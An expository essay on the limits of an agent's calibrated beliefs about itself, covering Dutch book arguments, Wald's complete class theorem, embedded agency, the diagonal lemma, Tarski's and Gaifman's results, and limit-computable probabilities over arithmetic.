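# Diagonal arguments and the limits of an agent's calibrated beliefs about itself

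## Background: what Bayesian theory promises, and how a belief can be about itself

Bayesian epistemology represents an agent's confidence in a sentence by a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, and gives rules for how a rational agent's credences should fit together and change with evidence. The sentences are usually about something other than the agent, such as tomorrow's weather or the bias of a coin. But an agent can also have credences about its own credences, and a rich enough language contains sentences that amount to claims about the agent's credence in those very sentences. Logicians build such sentences with a diagonal argument. Kurt Gödel used this technique to show that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Alfred Tarski used it to show that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Applied to belief, it shows that no agent can meet certain combinations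 of demands, although each demand looks reasonable by itself.

### Credences, coherence and conditioning

P(φ) is the agent's credence in the sentence φ. Mathematicians more often attach probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) attaches them to sentences because self-reference depends on a sentence's internal structure, which a set of outcomes lacks.

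The function P is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms: no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and if φ and ψ exclude each other then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), that logically equivalent sentences get equal credence, and that P(φ) is at most P(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ. For an agent that reasons about numbers, coherence also requires credence 1 in whatever the axioms of arithmetic prove, and therefore equal credence in any two sentences they prove equivalent.

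That is a severe idealisation, because an agent that can be unsure how a coin will land must still be certain of the result of every calculation, even one nobody has done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since any statement implies a mathematical truth, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

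A Bayesian agent updates on evidence by conditioning. When it learns E and nothing more, it changes its credence in any sentence A to P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided P(E) was above zero. For example, suppose someone has credence 0.5 that it is raining and 0.4 that it is raining and the train is late. If they learn only that it is raining, their credence that the train is late should become 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

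### The sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey gave one reason for credences to obey these rules in 1926, when he remarked, more or less in passing, that a cunning bettor could make a book (a set of bets) against a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, so that the person would lose whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti called credences "coherent" if they are safe from such a book. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a credence of q in φ goes with a willingness to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

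A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the simplest case. An agent has credence 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation. A bookmaker sells it two tickets for a total of $1.02, one paying $1 if the sentence is true and the other paying $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. If the two credences were 0.40 each, the bookmaker would instead buy the tickets from the agent for 80 cents, and the agent would have to pay out a dollar. Similar bets guarantee a loss to an agent whose credences violate any of the probability axioms. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent with coherent credences.

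David Lewis extended the argument to conditioning. Take the train again, and suppose the agent plans, on learning that it is raining, to move its credence in a late train to 0.6 instead of 0.8. In advance the bookmaker sells it three tickets:

- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the train is late;
- for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if it stays dry;
- for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if it rains.

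Each price is fair by the agent's own credences, and the total is 90 cents. If it stays dry, the agent gets 80 cents back. If it rains, the agent gets 20 cents from the last ticket, and the bookmaker buys back the first one for 60 cents, which is now the agent's own price for it. The agent again gets 80 cents, so it loses 10 cents either way. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the scheme works only if the agent has committed itself beforehand to a particular deviant rule, because the bookmaker can't plan bets around someone who merely changes her mind.

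The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because an agent can decline to bet. Alan Hájek added that incoherent prices allow a sure gain as readily as a sure loss, since the same trades in reverse favour the agent. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the argument still holds as a point about how the agent evaluates bets. Given the usual link between credences and prices, an incoherent agent considers each of several bets fair although together they guarantee a loss, and it can discover this without outside information. That seems enough to make coherence a reasonable ideal, but not to show that every incoherent person is irrational. For example, someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is less than certain that it is true, is not obviously making a mistake.

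### Wald's complete class theorem

Further support comes from statistics and does not rely on bets. Abraham Wald judged decision rules, which map each possible body of data to an action, by their average loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Nobody who accepts the loss function has a reason to keep a dominated rule.

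*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses a coin to show how easily one can end up with such a rule. A forecaster announces the share of heads so far as the chance of heads on the next toss. After three heads in three tosses, she gives tails a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic loss, a standard way of scoring forecasts, the penalty is infinite if an outcome given zero probability happens. Any coin that can land both ways has some chance of producing such an outcome, so her average loss is infinite for every such coin. A rival who adds half a head and half a tail to the count announces a 0.875 chance of heads after the same tosses, has a finite average loss for every coin, and dominates her. The rival's rule is also Bayesian, because it comes from conditioning a particular prior, an initial spread of credence over the coin's possible biases.

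The complete class theorem generalises half of this observation. Roughly, every undominated rule is a Bayesian rule, one that minimises average loss weighted by some prior, or else a limit of Bayesian rules. With finitely many states and finite losses the proof is a piece of geometry:

1. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the various states. Tossing a biased coin to choose between two rules gives any point on the line between them, so the set of all such points is convex.
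2. An undominated rule sits on the lower edge of this set, because no other point is at least as low in every coordinate and lower in one.
3. Through a point on the edge of a convex set runs a flat surface that has the whole set on one side. The coefficients of this surface cannot be negative: making a rule worse in one state must never move it to the wrong side.
4. Rescale the coefficients so that they add up to 1. They are now a prior over the states, and the undominated rule has the lowest average loss under it.

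Conversely, if a prior gives positive weight to each of finitely many states, nothing dominates the rule that is best under that prior. Beyond finite cases, the result needs demanding conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe Wald's own regularity conditions as quite strong and note that one of the most familiar problems in statistics, estimating the mean of a bell curve under squared error, fails them. For a single unknown quantity, the sample mean is undominated in this problem, yet no prior makes it Bayesian. Bayesian estimates approach it as the prior spreads out without end, which is why the result needs the clause about limits.

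Both arguments assume, with little comment, that the agent's prices and rules do not affect the facts they are judged against. The bookmaker's tickets pay according to whether φ is true, and φ is true or false regardless of the price the agent puts on it. Wald compares all rules against the same list of states, and adopting a rule does not change which state obtains.

### Agents outside and inside the world

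An agent for which that presupposition holds is a dualistic agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the idea with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sits outside the game, affects it only through fixed channels, and never needs to treat himself as part of it. According to the Alignment Forum's *Embedded Agency* page, Bayesian theory in general implicitly assumes the same separation. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it has beliefs about. It is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and its own beliefs are among the facts about that world.

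The purest example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns by trial and reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a "Cartesian dualist" that takes itself to act on its environment from outside. AIXI is the best possible Bayesian agent for a very broad class of environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is not in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the environment contains a second agent running AIXI, the first assigns zero credence to the true environment, so guarantees that assume nonzero credence no longer apply.

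A belief can also be about itself in an everyday situation. Campbell-Moore adapts an example of Hilary Greaves's in which Alice is up for promotion and her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below one half. With a credence of 0.3 she gets it, and with 0.8 she does not. Her promotion is an ordinary fact that a colleague could bet on, but the price Alice herself puts on that bet helps to determine whether it pays.

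### Six demands

Garrabrant and colleagues list many features that one might want in a good reasoner, including computability, coherence, calibration and introspection. The following list is shorter and stricter, with six requirements for an agent's credences. "Bayesian-style completeness" is a working name for meeting all six.

- A credence for every sentence. P(φ) exists for each sentence of the language, including sentences about the agent's own credences.
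- Coherence, as defined above, with the axioms of arithmetic included.
- Correctness about the numbers. The agent's credences concern the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and not some other structure in which the same axioms happen to hold. Haim Gaifman gave this a precise form, as a condition on credences in statements about all numbers.
- Exact introspection. Whenever the agent's credence in a sentence is r, the agent is certain that its credence in that sentence is r.
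- Calibration. Of the events to which the agent gives credence r, a share r happen in the long run.
- Computability. Some program, given any sentence, works out the agent's credence in it to any precision one asks for.

The name is unrelated both to completeness in logic, where a complete system proves or refutes every sentence, and to the "complete" in Wald's theorem.

The list is a standard for comparing theories. No existing theorem guarantees all six demands, even for a dualistic agent, so embedded agents have not lost something that Bayesians once had. The sure-loss argument supports coherence and conditioning. Wald's theorem supplies a prior over a list of states fixed in advance. Neither result gives the agent knowledge of its own credences or a program for computing them.

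Two of the six, coherence and computability, conflict even when no belief is about itself. A coherent agent gives credence 1 to everything the axioms of arithmetic prove and credence 0 to everything they refute. A program that computed those credences to within a quarter could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible by a standard result of computability theory if the axioms are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for a computable process whose credences become coherent only in the limit. Even this weaker requirement rules out some proposals. They cite a 2013 scheme by Hutter and colleagues, which Sawin and Demski showed has no computable approximation. So when a later construction doesn't satisfy the whole list, we have to check whether self-reference caused the failure or whether it would have happened anyway.

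### Sentences as numbers

For an agent to have beliefs about its credences, its language needs a way to mention sentences, usually by letting numbers stand for them. The starting point is the language of arithmetic, which has the usual logical vocabulary and symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication. Its standard axioms, called Peano arithmetic, are the basic rules for these operations plus the principle of mathematical induction.

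We can code each sentence as a single number by giving every symbol a number and combining the numbers of the symbols in the sentence. One way is to use them, in order, as exponents on successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the sentence "0 = 0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the sentence from its code. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the expression in the language that names the code of φ. Operations on sentences, such as putting "not" in front or replacing a variable by a number, become calculations on codes that we can carry out in Peano arithmetic.

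We next add a symbol Pr to the agent's language, meant to stand for the agent's credences, so that Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.7 is a sentence about the number that codes φ. (Pairs of whole numbers can represent fractions.) Much of what follows depends on distinguishing Pr from P, which is the agent's credence function as an outside observer would describe it. Even if P(φ) = 0.7 is true of the agent, the agent can believe or doubt the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.7". If it gives that sentence a credence of only 0.1, it is badly wrong about itself. The grammar does not require Pr to match P. One way to tie them together is exact introspection, which requires that P(Pr(⌜φ⌝) = r) = 1 whenever P(φ) = r. We write Pr(φ) for Pr(⌜φ⌝) where the corner marks would only distract.

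One could try to avoid trouble by choosing a weaker language that rules out self-reference. Campbell-Moore discusses two options. The first is a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can refer only to credences in sentences of the languages below it. The second treats "the credence in … is at least r" as an operator, a phrase that, like "not", goes in front of a sentence, so the language never mentions sentences as objects. But neither approach can easily express general claims about sentences, such as "every theorem has credence 1", which is close to a probability axiom, or "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some credence strictly between 0 and 1".

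Her other reason for allowing self-reference is that people do it by accident. A candidate for prime minister might announce that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today, without knowing that he is about to win. His remark then applies to itself, though nobody could tell this from its grammar. Neither reason seems to me to be special pleading, because a theory of belief that avoided self-reference by being unable to state its own axioms would be a poor alternative.

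### The diagonal lemma and the belief liar

Once sentences have codes, self-reference needs no further permission. Let F(v) be any formula with one open place v, so that it expresses some property of numbers. The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence δ for which Peano arithmetic proves

δ ↔ F(⌜δ⌝).

In words, δ is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property F. The proof takes four steps.

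1. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code m and putting the number n in its open place. This is a mechanical operation on symbols, so Peano arithmetic can compute its value in every particular case.
2. Let A(v) be the formula F(sub(v, v)). It expresses the following property of a number v: the sentence that results from putting v into the formula with code v has a code with property F.
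3. The formula A(v) has a code of its own. Call it m, and let δ be the sentence A(m), which is F(sub(m, m)) written out in full.
4. By the definition in step 1, sub(m, m) is the code of the sentence that results from putting m into the formula with code m. That formula is A(v), so the sentence is A(m), which is δ. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that sub(m, m) = ⌜δ⌝, and replacing one by the other in F(sub(m, m)) gives F(⌜δ⌝). ∎

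The word "diagonal" comes from picturing a table with a row for each formula and a column for each number. The entries where a formula is applied to its own code lie along the diagonal, and sub(v, v) picks out exactly those entries. The proof doesn't depend on what F means, so it works as well for a property that involves the new symbol Pr as for "is even".

So let F(v) be "Pr(v) < 0.5". The lemma supplies a sentence β such that Peano arithmetic proves

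β ↔ Pr(⌜β⌝) < 0.5.

This is the belief liar for r = 0.5, which Campbell-Moore calls the probabilistic liar. It is the counterpart, for credence, of the liar sentence "this sentence is not true". Any other rational threshold r between 0 and 1 gives a belief liar in the same way. The belief liar has the same form as Alice's promotion, but Alice might doubt what she has heard about her boss, and so not believe that her promotion depends on her confidence. A coherent agent cannot doubt the equivalence for β, because it is a theorem of arithmetic and a coherent agent is certain of every theorem.

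## Tarski and Gaifman: probabilities that are right about all numbers cannot be defined

The diagonal lemma works for any formula with one open place, so it applies to truth as well as to credence. For truth, it gives Tarski's theorem, which limits what an agent can believe about the ordinary numbers even if the agent never considers its own beliefs.

### Tarski's theorem

A formula of arithmetic defines a set of numbers if it is true of the numbers in the set and of no others. For example, "there is an x such that v = x + x" defines the even numbers. Sentences have numbers as codes, and Tarski proved that no formula defines the set of codes of true sentences. Here "true" means true in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers.

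1. Suppose some formula T(v) did. Then for every sentence φ of arithmetic, T(⌜φ⌝) is true exactly if φ is true.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not T(v)". It supplies a sentence λ such that Peano arithmetic proves λ ↔ not T(⌜λ⌝).
3. Whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true of the ordinary numbers. So λ is true exactly if T(⌜λ⌝) is false.
4. By step 1, T(⌜λ⌝) is false exactly if λ is false. So λ is true exactly if it is false, which is impossible. ∎

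Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. If a program can decide which numbers belong to a set, some formula defines that set, but formulas also define sets that no program can decide, such as the set of programs that eventually halt. Logicians rank sentences by the quantifiers they need. The lowest level contains sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "every even number between 2 and 1,000 is the sum of two primes", which a finite check can settle. The next level contains universal sentences (Π₁ in the usual notation), such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and their negations, which are existential. The level after that contains sentences of the form "for every x there is a y" (Π₂), such as the conjecture that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two. Each level has a formula that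 defines its true sentences, but by Tarski's theorem no single formula defines the true sentences of all levels.

### Gaifman's condition

Even if an agent is coherent and certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, that does not settle which structure its credences are about. The axioms are true of the ordinary numbers but also of nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers followed by infinitely large ones. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the credences of such an agent as uncertainty about which of these models is the true number system. This description is backed by a theorem that an assignment of credences is coherent exactly if some probability distribution over models makes P(φ) the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model.

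This allows a coherent agent to be certain of every instance of a general claim and still doubt the claim itself. Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". If the axioms are consistent, C(n) is true for every n, and Peano arithmetic can prove each instance by checking the number n. A coherent agent is therefore certain of each C(n), and of any finite number of these sentences together. But the sentence "for every n, C(n)" states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this if it is true. The sentence is false in some nonstandard models, where an infinitely large element counts as the code of a "proof". A coherent agent may therefore give the sentence credence 0.5, or even 0.

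Gaifman's condition, from 1964, excludes this. It requires, for every formula ψ(x), that

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

Equivalently, the credence that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the credences that at least one of the first n numbers has it. In the example, every finite conjunction has credence 1, so the agent must also be certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

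The condition also matters for learning from experience. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) aims to let an agent confirm a general hypothesis by observing its instances. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that every item in an endless sequence has some property. After it sees that the first n items have the property, its credence in the hypothesis is 0.2 divided by its earlier credence that they all would. Gaifman's condition makes the divisor fall towards 0.2 as n grows, so the credence rises towards 1. If the divisor levelled off at 0.5, the credence would stick at 0.4 however many items the agent observed. With Gaifman's condition, an agent can learn, in the limit, any universal hypothesis that starts with a credence above zero.

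Gaifman's condition has a drawback even apart from definability. Conditioning can never raise a credence of zero, so one might want an agent to give positive credence to every sentence that is true in at least one model. Hutter and colleagues call this the strong Cournot principle, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, and point out that it is incompatible with Gaifman's condition. For example, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true in some nonstandard models of arithmetic, so the strong principle requires positive credence in it, while Gaifman's condition requires zero. I would side with Gaifman here, because positive credence in this sentence would only keep the agent open to numbers that no one could ever count to. A weaker version of the principle is compatible with his condition.

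### Gaifman and Snir's framework

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir built a general theory of rational belief on this condition. Their language adds a few empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as H(v), which might mean that toss v of a coin lands heads. All possible worlds in the theory share the ordinary numbers, addition and multiplication, and differ only in the empirical facts. So H(13) is true in some worlds and false in others, but a true sentence of pure arithmetic is true in all of them and has credence 1.

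In this framework, as an agent gathers evidence that can distinguish any two worlds, its credence in any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two agents with different initial credences also come to agree, provided that neither initially ruled out what the other thought possible. Both results hold with probability 1, but only according to the agent's own credences. Gaifman and Snir call them "inner answers" to the question whether evidence reveals the truth.

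Gaifman and Snir also saw the conflict with Tarski's theorem. In their framework a sentence of arithmetic is true exactly if its credence is 1, so a formula that defined all the credences would define truth. They avoid this by calling a probability definable if some formula defines its values on just the elementary sentences. An elementary sentence combines simple empirical claims with "and", "or" and "not", as in "toss 3 lands heads and toss 8 does not". The credences in these sentences, together with Gaifman's condition and the facts of arithmetic, determine the credences in all others. For a fair coin with independent tosses, the credence in any particular pattern on five named tosses is 1/32, and this rule already implies certainty that heads will come up infinitely often. Most of the probabilities that statisticians use are definable in this sense, and even computable.

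The standard also let them compare probabilities by complexity. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that heads and tails will alternate forever, and no run of alternating tosses will change that. There is always a definable probability that rules out fewer hypotheses, but its values on elementary sentences are harder to define.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in the preprint *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, object that this solution defeats the purpose of the framework. They start from Hilary Putnam's two requirements for theories of inductive reasoning: the language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. Elementary sentences contain no arithmetic apart from names for numbers, so a probability that is definable in Gaifman and Snir's sense is accessible only on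 sentences that don't use the rich language.

The objection seems less serious for someone who wants to compare hypotheses about coins and takes the arithmetic for granted, because the elementary credences then contain everything that distinguishes one prior from another. But an embedded reasoner has to work out its mathematics, so it can't take arithmetical truth for granted.

### Why the condition leaves only truth

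Suppose we keep Gaifman's condition but, instead of assuming that the agent knows every arithmetical truth, require only that its probability function P be coherent and assign probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which admit nonstandard models. Mercier and colleagues prove that P(φ) = 1 still holds for every true sentence φ of arithmetic and P(φ) = 0 for every false one.

The proof is an induction on the number of unbounded quantifiers. Any sentence is logically equivalent to one with these quantifiers at the front, and a coherent agent gives both the same credence.

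1. Suppose φ has only bounded quantifiers. Then a finite calculation settles it, and Peano arithmetic can carry out the calculation. The axioms prove φ if it is true and refute it if it is false, so P(φ) is 1 or 0 accordingly.
2. Suppose the claim holds for sentences with k unbounded quantifiers at the front, and take a true sentence "for some x, ψ(x)" with one more. Then ψ(n) is true for some particular n. By assumption P(ψ(n)) = 1, and since ψ(n) implies the existential sentence, that sentence also has credence 1.
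3. Now suppose "for some x, ψ(x)" is false. Then ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on are all false, and by assumption they all have credence 0. The credence that one of the first n holds is at most the sum of n zeros. By Gaifman's condition, the credence in the existential sentence is the limit of these values, which is 0.
4. A universal sentence "for every x, ψ(x)" is the negation of "for some x, not ψ(x)". Steps 2 and 3 settle the second sentence, and P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ) then settles the first. ∎

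Only step 3 uses Gaifman's condition, which it needs from the first level upwards. The axioms prove every true existential sentence with a bounded core, because one can exhibit the number, but they don't refute every false one. For example, "There is a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms" is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the axioms cannot refute it.

It follows that P is not definable. To define P, whose values are real numbers, a formula must pick out, for each sentence and each n, a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of the sentence's credence. If such a formula existed, then "the rational number picked out within a quarter of P(φ) is greater than one half" would be true of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The argument uses only the case n = 2, so no formula can give the agent's credences even to within a quarter.

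Dropping the condition also doesn't help if every possible world still has the ordinary numbers as its domain, because that assumption implies the condition, as Mercier and colleagues show. Coherent credences correspond to a measure (a way of assigning sizes) on the set of worlds. If every individual in every world is one of 0, 1, 2 and so on, then the worlds in which something has a property are those in which 0 has it, together with those in which 1 has it, and so on. The size of this union is the limit of the sizes of the unions of its first n sets, which is what Gaifman's condition states.

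One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the language. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level, so an agent with credences only in those sentences could satisfy Gaifman's condition with definable credences. But these credences could be computable only if the language excluded unbounded quantifiers altogether. Mercier and colleagues consider this too drastic to take seriously, and they seem right, since such an agent could not even have an opinion on Goldbach's conjecture.

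Another option is to add new vocabulary. The theorem shows that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines P, but a new symbol Pr might stand for it. The best-known construction that adds such a symbol, by Christiano and colleagues in 2013, still does not satisfy Gaifman's condition.

### A probability that a program can approach

If we give up the condition, coherent probabilities over arithmetic are much easier to construct. Mercier and colleagues build one from an observation that Solomon Feferman made in 1960. They list all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, start with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and go through the list in order. If the sentences accepted so far refute φₙ, they add "not φₙ". Otherwise they add φₙ. The final collection is a complete consistent extension of arithmetic, which means that it contains every sentence or its negation and that no contradiction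 follows from it. Assigning credence 1 to the sentences in it and credence 0 to the rest gives a coherent probability.

No program can carry out these steps as described, because a search for a refutation may never end. But a program can guess the results by looking, at stage s, only at proofs of up to s steps. It accepts φ₁ unless it has found a refutation, then φ₂ on the same terms, and so on. When it finds a new refutation, it reverses that decision and reconsiders the later ones. It reverses the first decision at most once, and while the first decision stands, it reverses the second at most once. By the same reasoning, the first ten decisions can change at most 1,023 times in total. So the guesses for every sentence eventually settle on the right answer, although an observer cannot in general tell whether the last change has happened.

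A credence function P is limit-computable if some program takes a sentence φ and a stage m and returns a rational number M_m(φ), and these numbers approach P(φ) as m grows. The program need not indicate how close its current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Every limit-computable function is definable in arithmetic, so Feferman's kind of probability must violate Gaifman's condition somewhere. This happens, for example, if "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" comes first in the list. The axioms don't refute it, so the agent accepts it. The agent is then certain that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but also certain of each particular number that it does not.

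An agent with only the credences 0 and 1 can't learn by conditioning. Mercier and colleagues solve this by averaging completions. For example, we can start one completion from the axioms plus "toss 1 lands heads" and another from the axioms plus "toss 1 lands tails", and give each a weight of one half. Evidence about the toss then shifts credence between the two completions. The average is still coherent and limit-computable.

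*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) adapts a more flexible scheme that Demski proposed in 2012. The scheme generates random computer programs instead of using a fixed list. It treats each program's output as a set of claims and adds them to a collection if they are consistent with what the collection already contains. P(φ) is the chance that φ ends up in the completed collection. Any sentence consistent with the axioms has a positive credence, because some program outputs that sentence alone and has a positive chance of being drawn first. If that program is 20 bits long, its chance of being drawn first is at least one in about a million. So P satisfies the strong Cournot principle that Gaifman's condition excludes, and it is again limit-computable.

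Without the condition, any coherent P still corresponds to a standard, countably additive probability measure, meaning that the measure of a countable union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures. However, the measure now covers nonstandard models too.

### Why no program computes one

This approach can achieve limit-computability at best. The discussion of the six demands based the conflict between coherence and computability on a standard result about separating provable sentences from refutable ones. Mercier and colleagues prove the conflict in another way, which shows what a program could do if it had coherent credences.

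Suppose P is coherent, certain of the axioms, and computable to any precision. Then we can write a program that goes through the sentences in order and chooses each one or its negation, keeping P's credence in the conjunction of its choices above zero.

1. Let κ be the conjunction of the choices so far, with P(κ) > 0. For the next sentence φ, coherence gives P(κ and φ) + P(κ and not φ) = P(κ). At least one of the two terms is therefore positive.
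2. The program computes both terms to greater and greater precision until one of them is clearly above zero. This must happen after finitely many steps. The program then makes the corresponding choice and goes on to the next sentence.
3. The resulting collection contains every sentence or its negation. It is consistent with the axioms, because every finite part of it has positive credence and a coherent agent gives credence 0 to whatever the axioms refute. It contains every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0.

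The program has computed a complete consistent extension of arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it, no such extension is computable. So P is not computable either. ∎

The program in step 2 only has to run until it confirms that one of two numbers is positive. It never has to decide whether a credence is exactly zero, which it might not be able to do.

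A program approaches a credence from below if it produces lower bounds that converge to it. For a coherent agent, doing this for every credence is no easier than computing them all. A lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), so the program would also approach every credence from above, and could therefore compute each one.

A computable agent must therefore be incoherent somewhere. The essay *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* makes a stronger claim. If a program computes a probability distribution over complete assignments of true and false to sentences, the consistent assignments together have probability zero. The essay accepts this result, because uncertainty about mathematics consists of giving some credence to combinations that are in fact impossible, which an agent has to do if it can't see all the consequences of its beliefs.

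### The agent's computations are facts about numbers

These proofs concern beliefs about numbers and use no sentence about anyone's credences, so they would apply even to a dualistic agent that had no interest in itself. But if a program produces the agent's credences, arithmetic can also describe what the program does, because we can code the program and each step of its run as numbers, just as we coded sentences. Whenever a computation halts with some output, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, because a record of the run is in effect a proof. So the agent can state a sentence such as "at stage 1,000 my program's guess about φ is below 0.5" in the language of arithmetic, without a special symbol Pr.

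A result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski obtained in July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that researches AI safety, shows the connection particularly clearly. It concerns the seemingly reasonable demand that an agent who keeps seeing instances of a true universal sentence should become certain of it in the limit. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable process of belief meets this demand and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting credences to some short, true sentences one level up, of the form "for every x there is a y".

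We can derive a result of this kind from the diagonal lemma. Let M_m(φ) be the agent's guesses, suppose that they converge to P(φ), and suppose that P is 1 for every true universal sentence. Choose a small threshold, say 0.01. The lemma supplies a sentence δ that is provably equivalent to

for every n there is an m greater than n such that M_m(δ) < 0.01.

In words, δ is equivalent to the claim that the agent's guesses about δ keep falling below 0.01.

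1. Suppose δ is false. Then from some stage n onwards every guess about δ is at least 0.01, so P(δ) is at least 0.01.
2. For that particular n, "every guess about δ after stage n is at least 0.01" is a true universal sentence. By assumption the agent's limiting credence in it is 1. It implies that δ is false, so coherence requires P(δ) = 0. This contradicts step 1.
3. So δ is true, and the guesses fall below 0.01 again and again. Since they converge, P(δ) is at most 0.01. ∎

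The agent thus ends up almost certain that a true sentence is false, and we can make the threshold as small as we like. The sentence δ resembles the belief liar, but it is purely arithmetical and concerns a program's successive outputs. The only coherence the proof requires is that the agent's credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that the agent is certain of whatever follows from something it is certain of. The proof would therefore apply even to agents whose other credences are badly incoherent.

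This also shows more precisely what we give up by imposing Gaifman's condition. Under the full condition, the agent is right at every level, but no program can approach its credences. If we require the agent to be right only about universal sentences, and a program can approach its credences, then the agent must be badly wrong at the next level, so the problem arises even for sentences with few quantifiers.

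### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Mercier and colleagues argue that, for finite reasoners, a credence that can be computed only in the limit is as useless as one that arithmetic can't define, because the agent never knows how far it still has to go. Updating the prior doesn't help. A conditional credence is a ratio of two prior credences, so it is also limit-computable and just as uninformative along the way.

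Mercier and colleagues consider the reply that scientists routinely apply long-run statistical guarantees to finite samples. They answer that statisticians usually know something about the rate at which their estimates improve, and that sensible scientists don't trust a method without this knowledge; here there is no such rate.

That answer is correct, and no other construction would supply the missing rate. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin of error, a stage after which the agent's guesses stay within that margin of its credence. We could then compute the credence to any precision by running the agent to the right stage, but we have just seen that no coherent agent certain of Peano arithmetic has computable credences.

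In their work on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues give a further reason for dissatisfaction, which is that coherence in the limit places no constraint on any particular guess. An agent could give arbitrary credences to the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, move to 0 or 1 once it computes the digit, and still be coherent in the limit. Its credences would be worthless before the computation, which is when they are needed.

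An agent that conditions on each theorem it learns does not automatically reach a coherent limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that someone who reveals only provable statements, but chooses their order, can make such an agent's credence rise and fall forever. It also presents a construction by Sam Eisenstat that can't be manipulated this way and converges to a coherent distribution. So two computable agents with the same axioms can differ greatly in how well they behave on the way to the limit.

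For this reason the comparison with undefinable credences seems too strong. A limit-computable credence comes with a program that we can run, and we can impose conditions on the program's guesses as well as on their limit. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one such set of conditions, called inductive coherence. Suppose a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, produces an infinite sequence of theorems, the nth of which may have a very long proof. An inductively coherent agent's credence in the nth theorem at stage n must tend to 1, so the agent must learn to trust the sequence long before it could check the proofs. Now suppose a fast program produces an infinite sequence of triples of sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, though perhaps not which one. The sum of the agent's credences in the nth triple at stage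 n must also tend to 1. The randomised completion of the axioms has a computable approximation that meets both conditions.

These are still guarantees about the long run, with no date by which they must hold, and they leave gaps. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect that their agent would settle on a credence of one tenth that a distant digit of π is a 7 when it has no better method of predicting the digit. The algorithm in *Logical Induction*, which came later the same year, does settle on one tenth.

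Mercier and colleagues suggest instead dropping the requirement that an agent be certain of theorems. The agent might have to be certain of B only once it has learned both A and "if A then B". This would give up most of coherence at the outset in the hope of having computable credences at every stage. They leave open whether an interesting theory of that kind exists.

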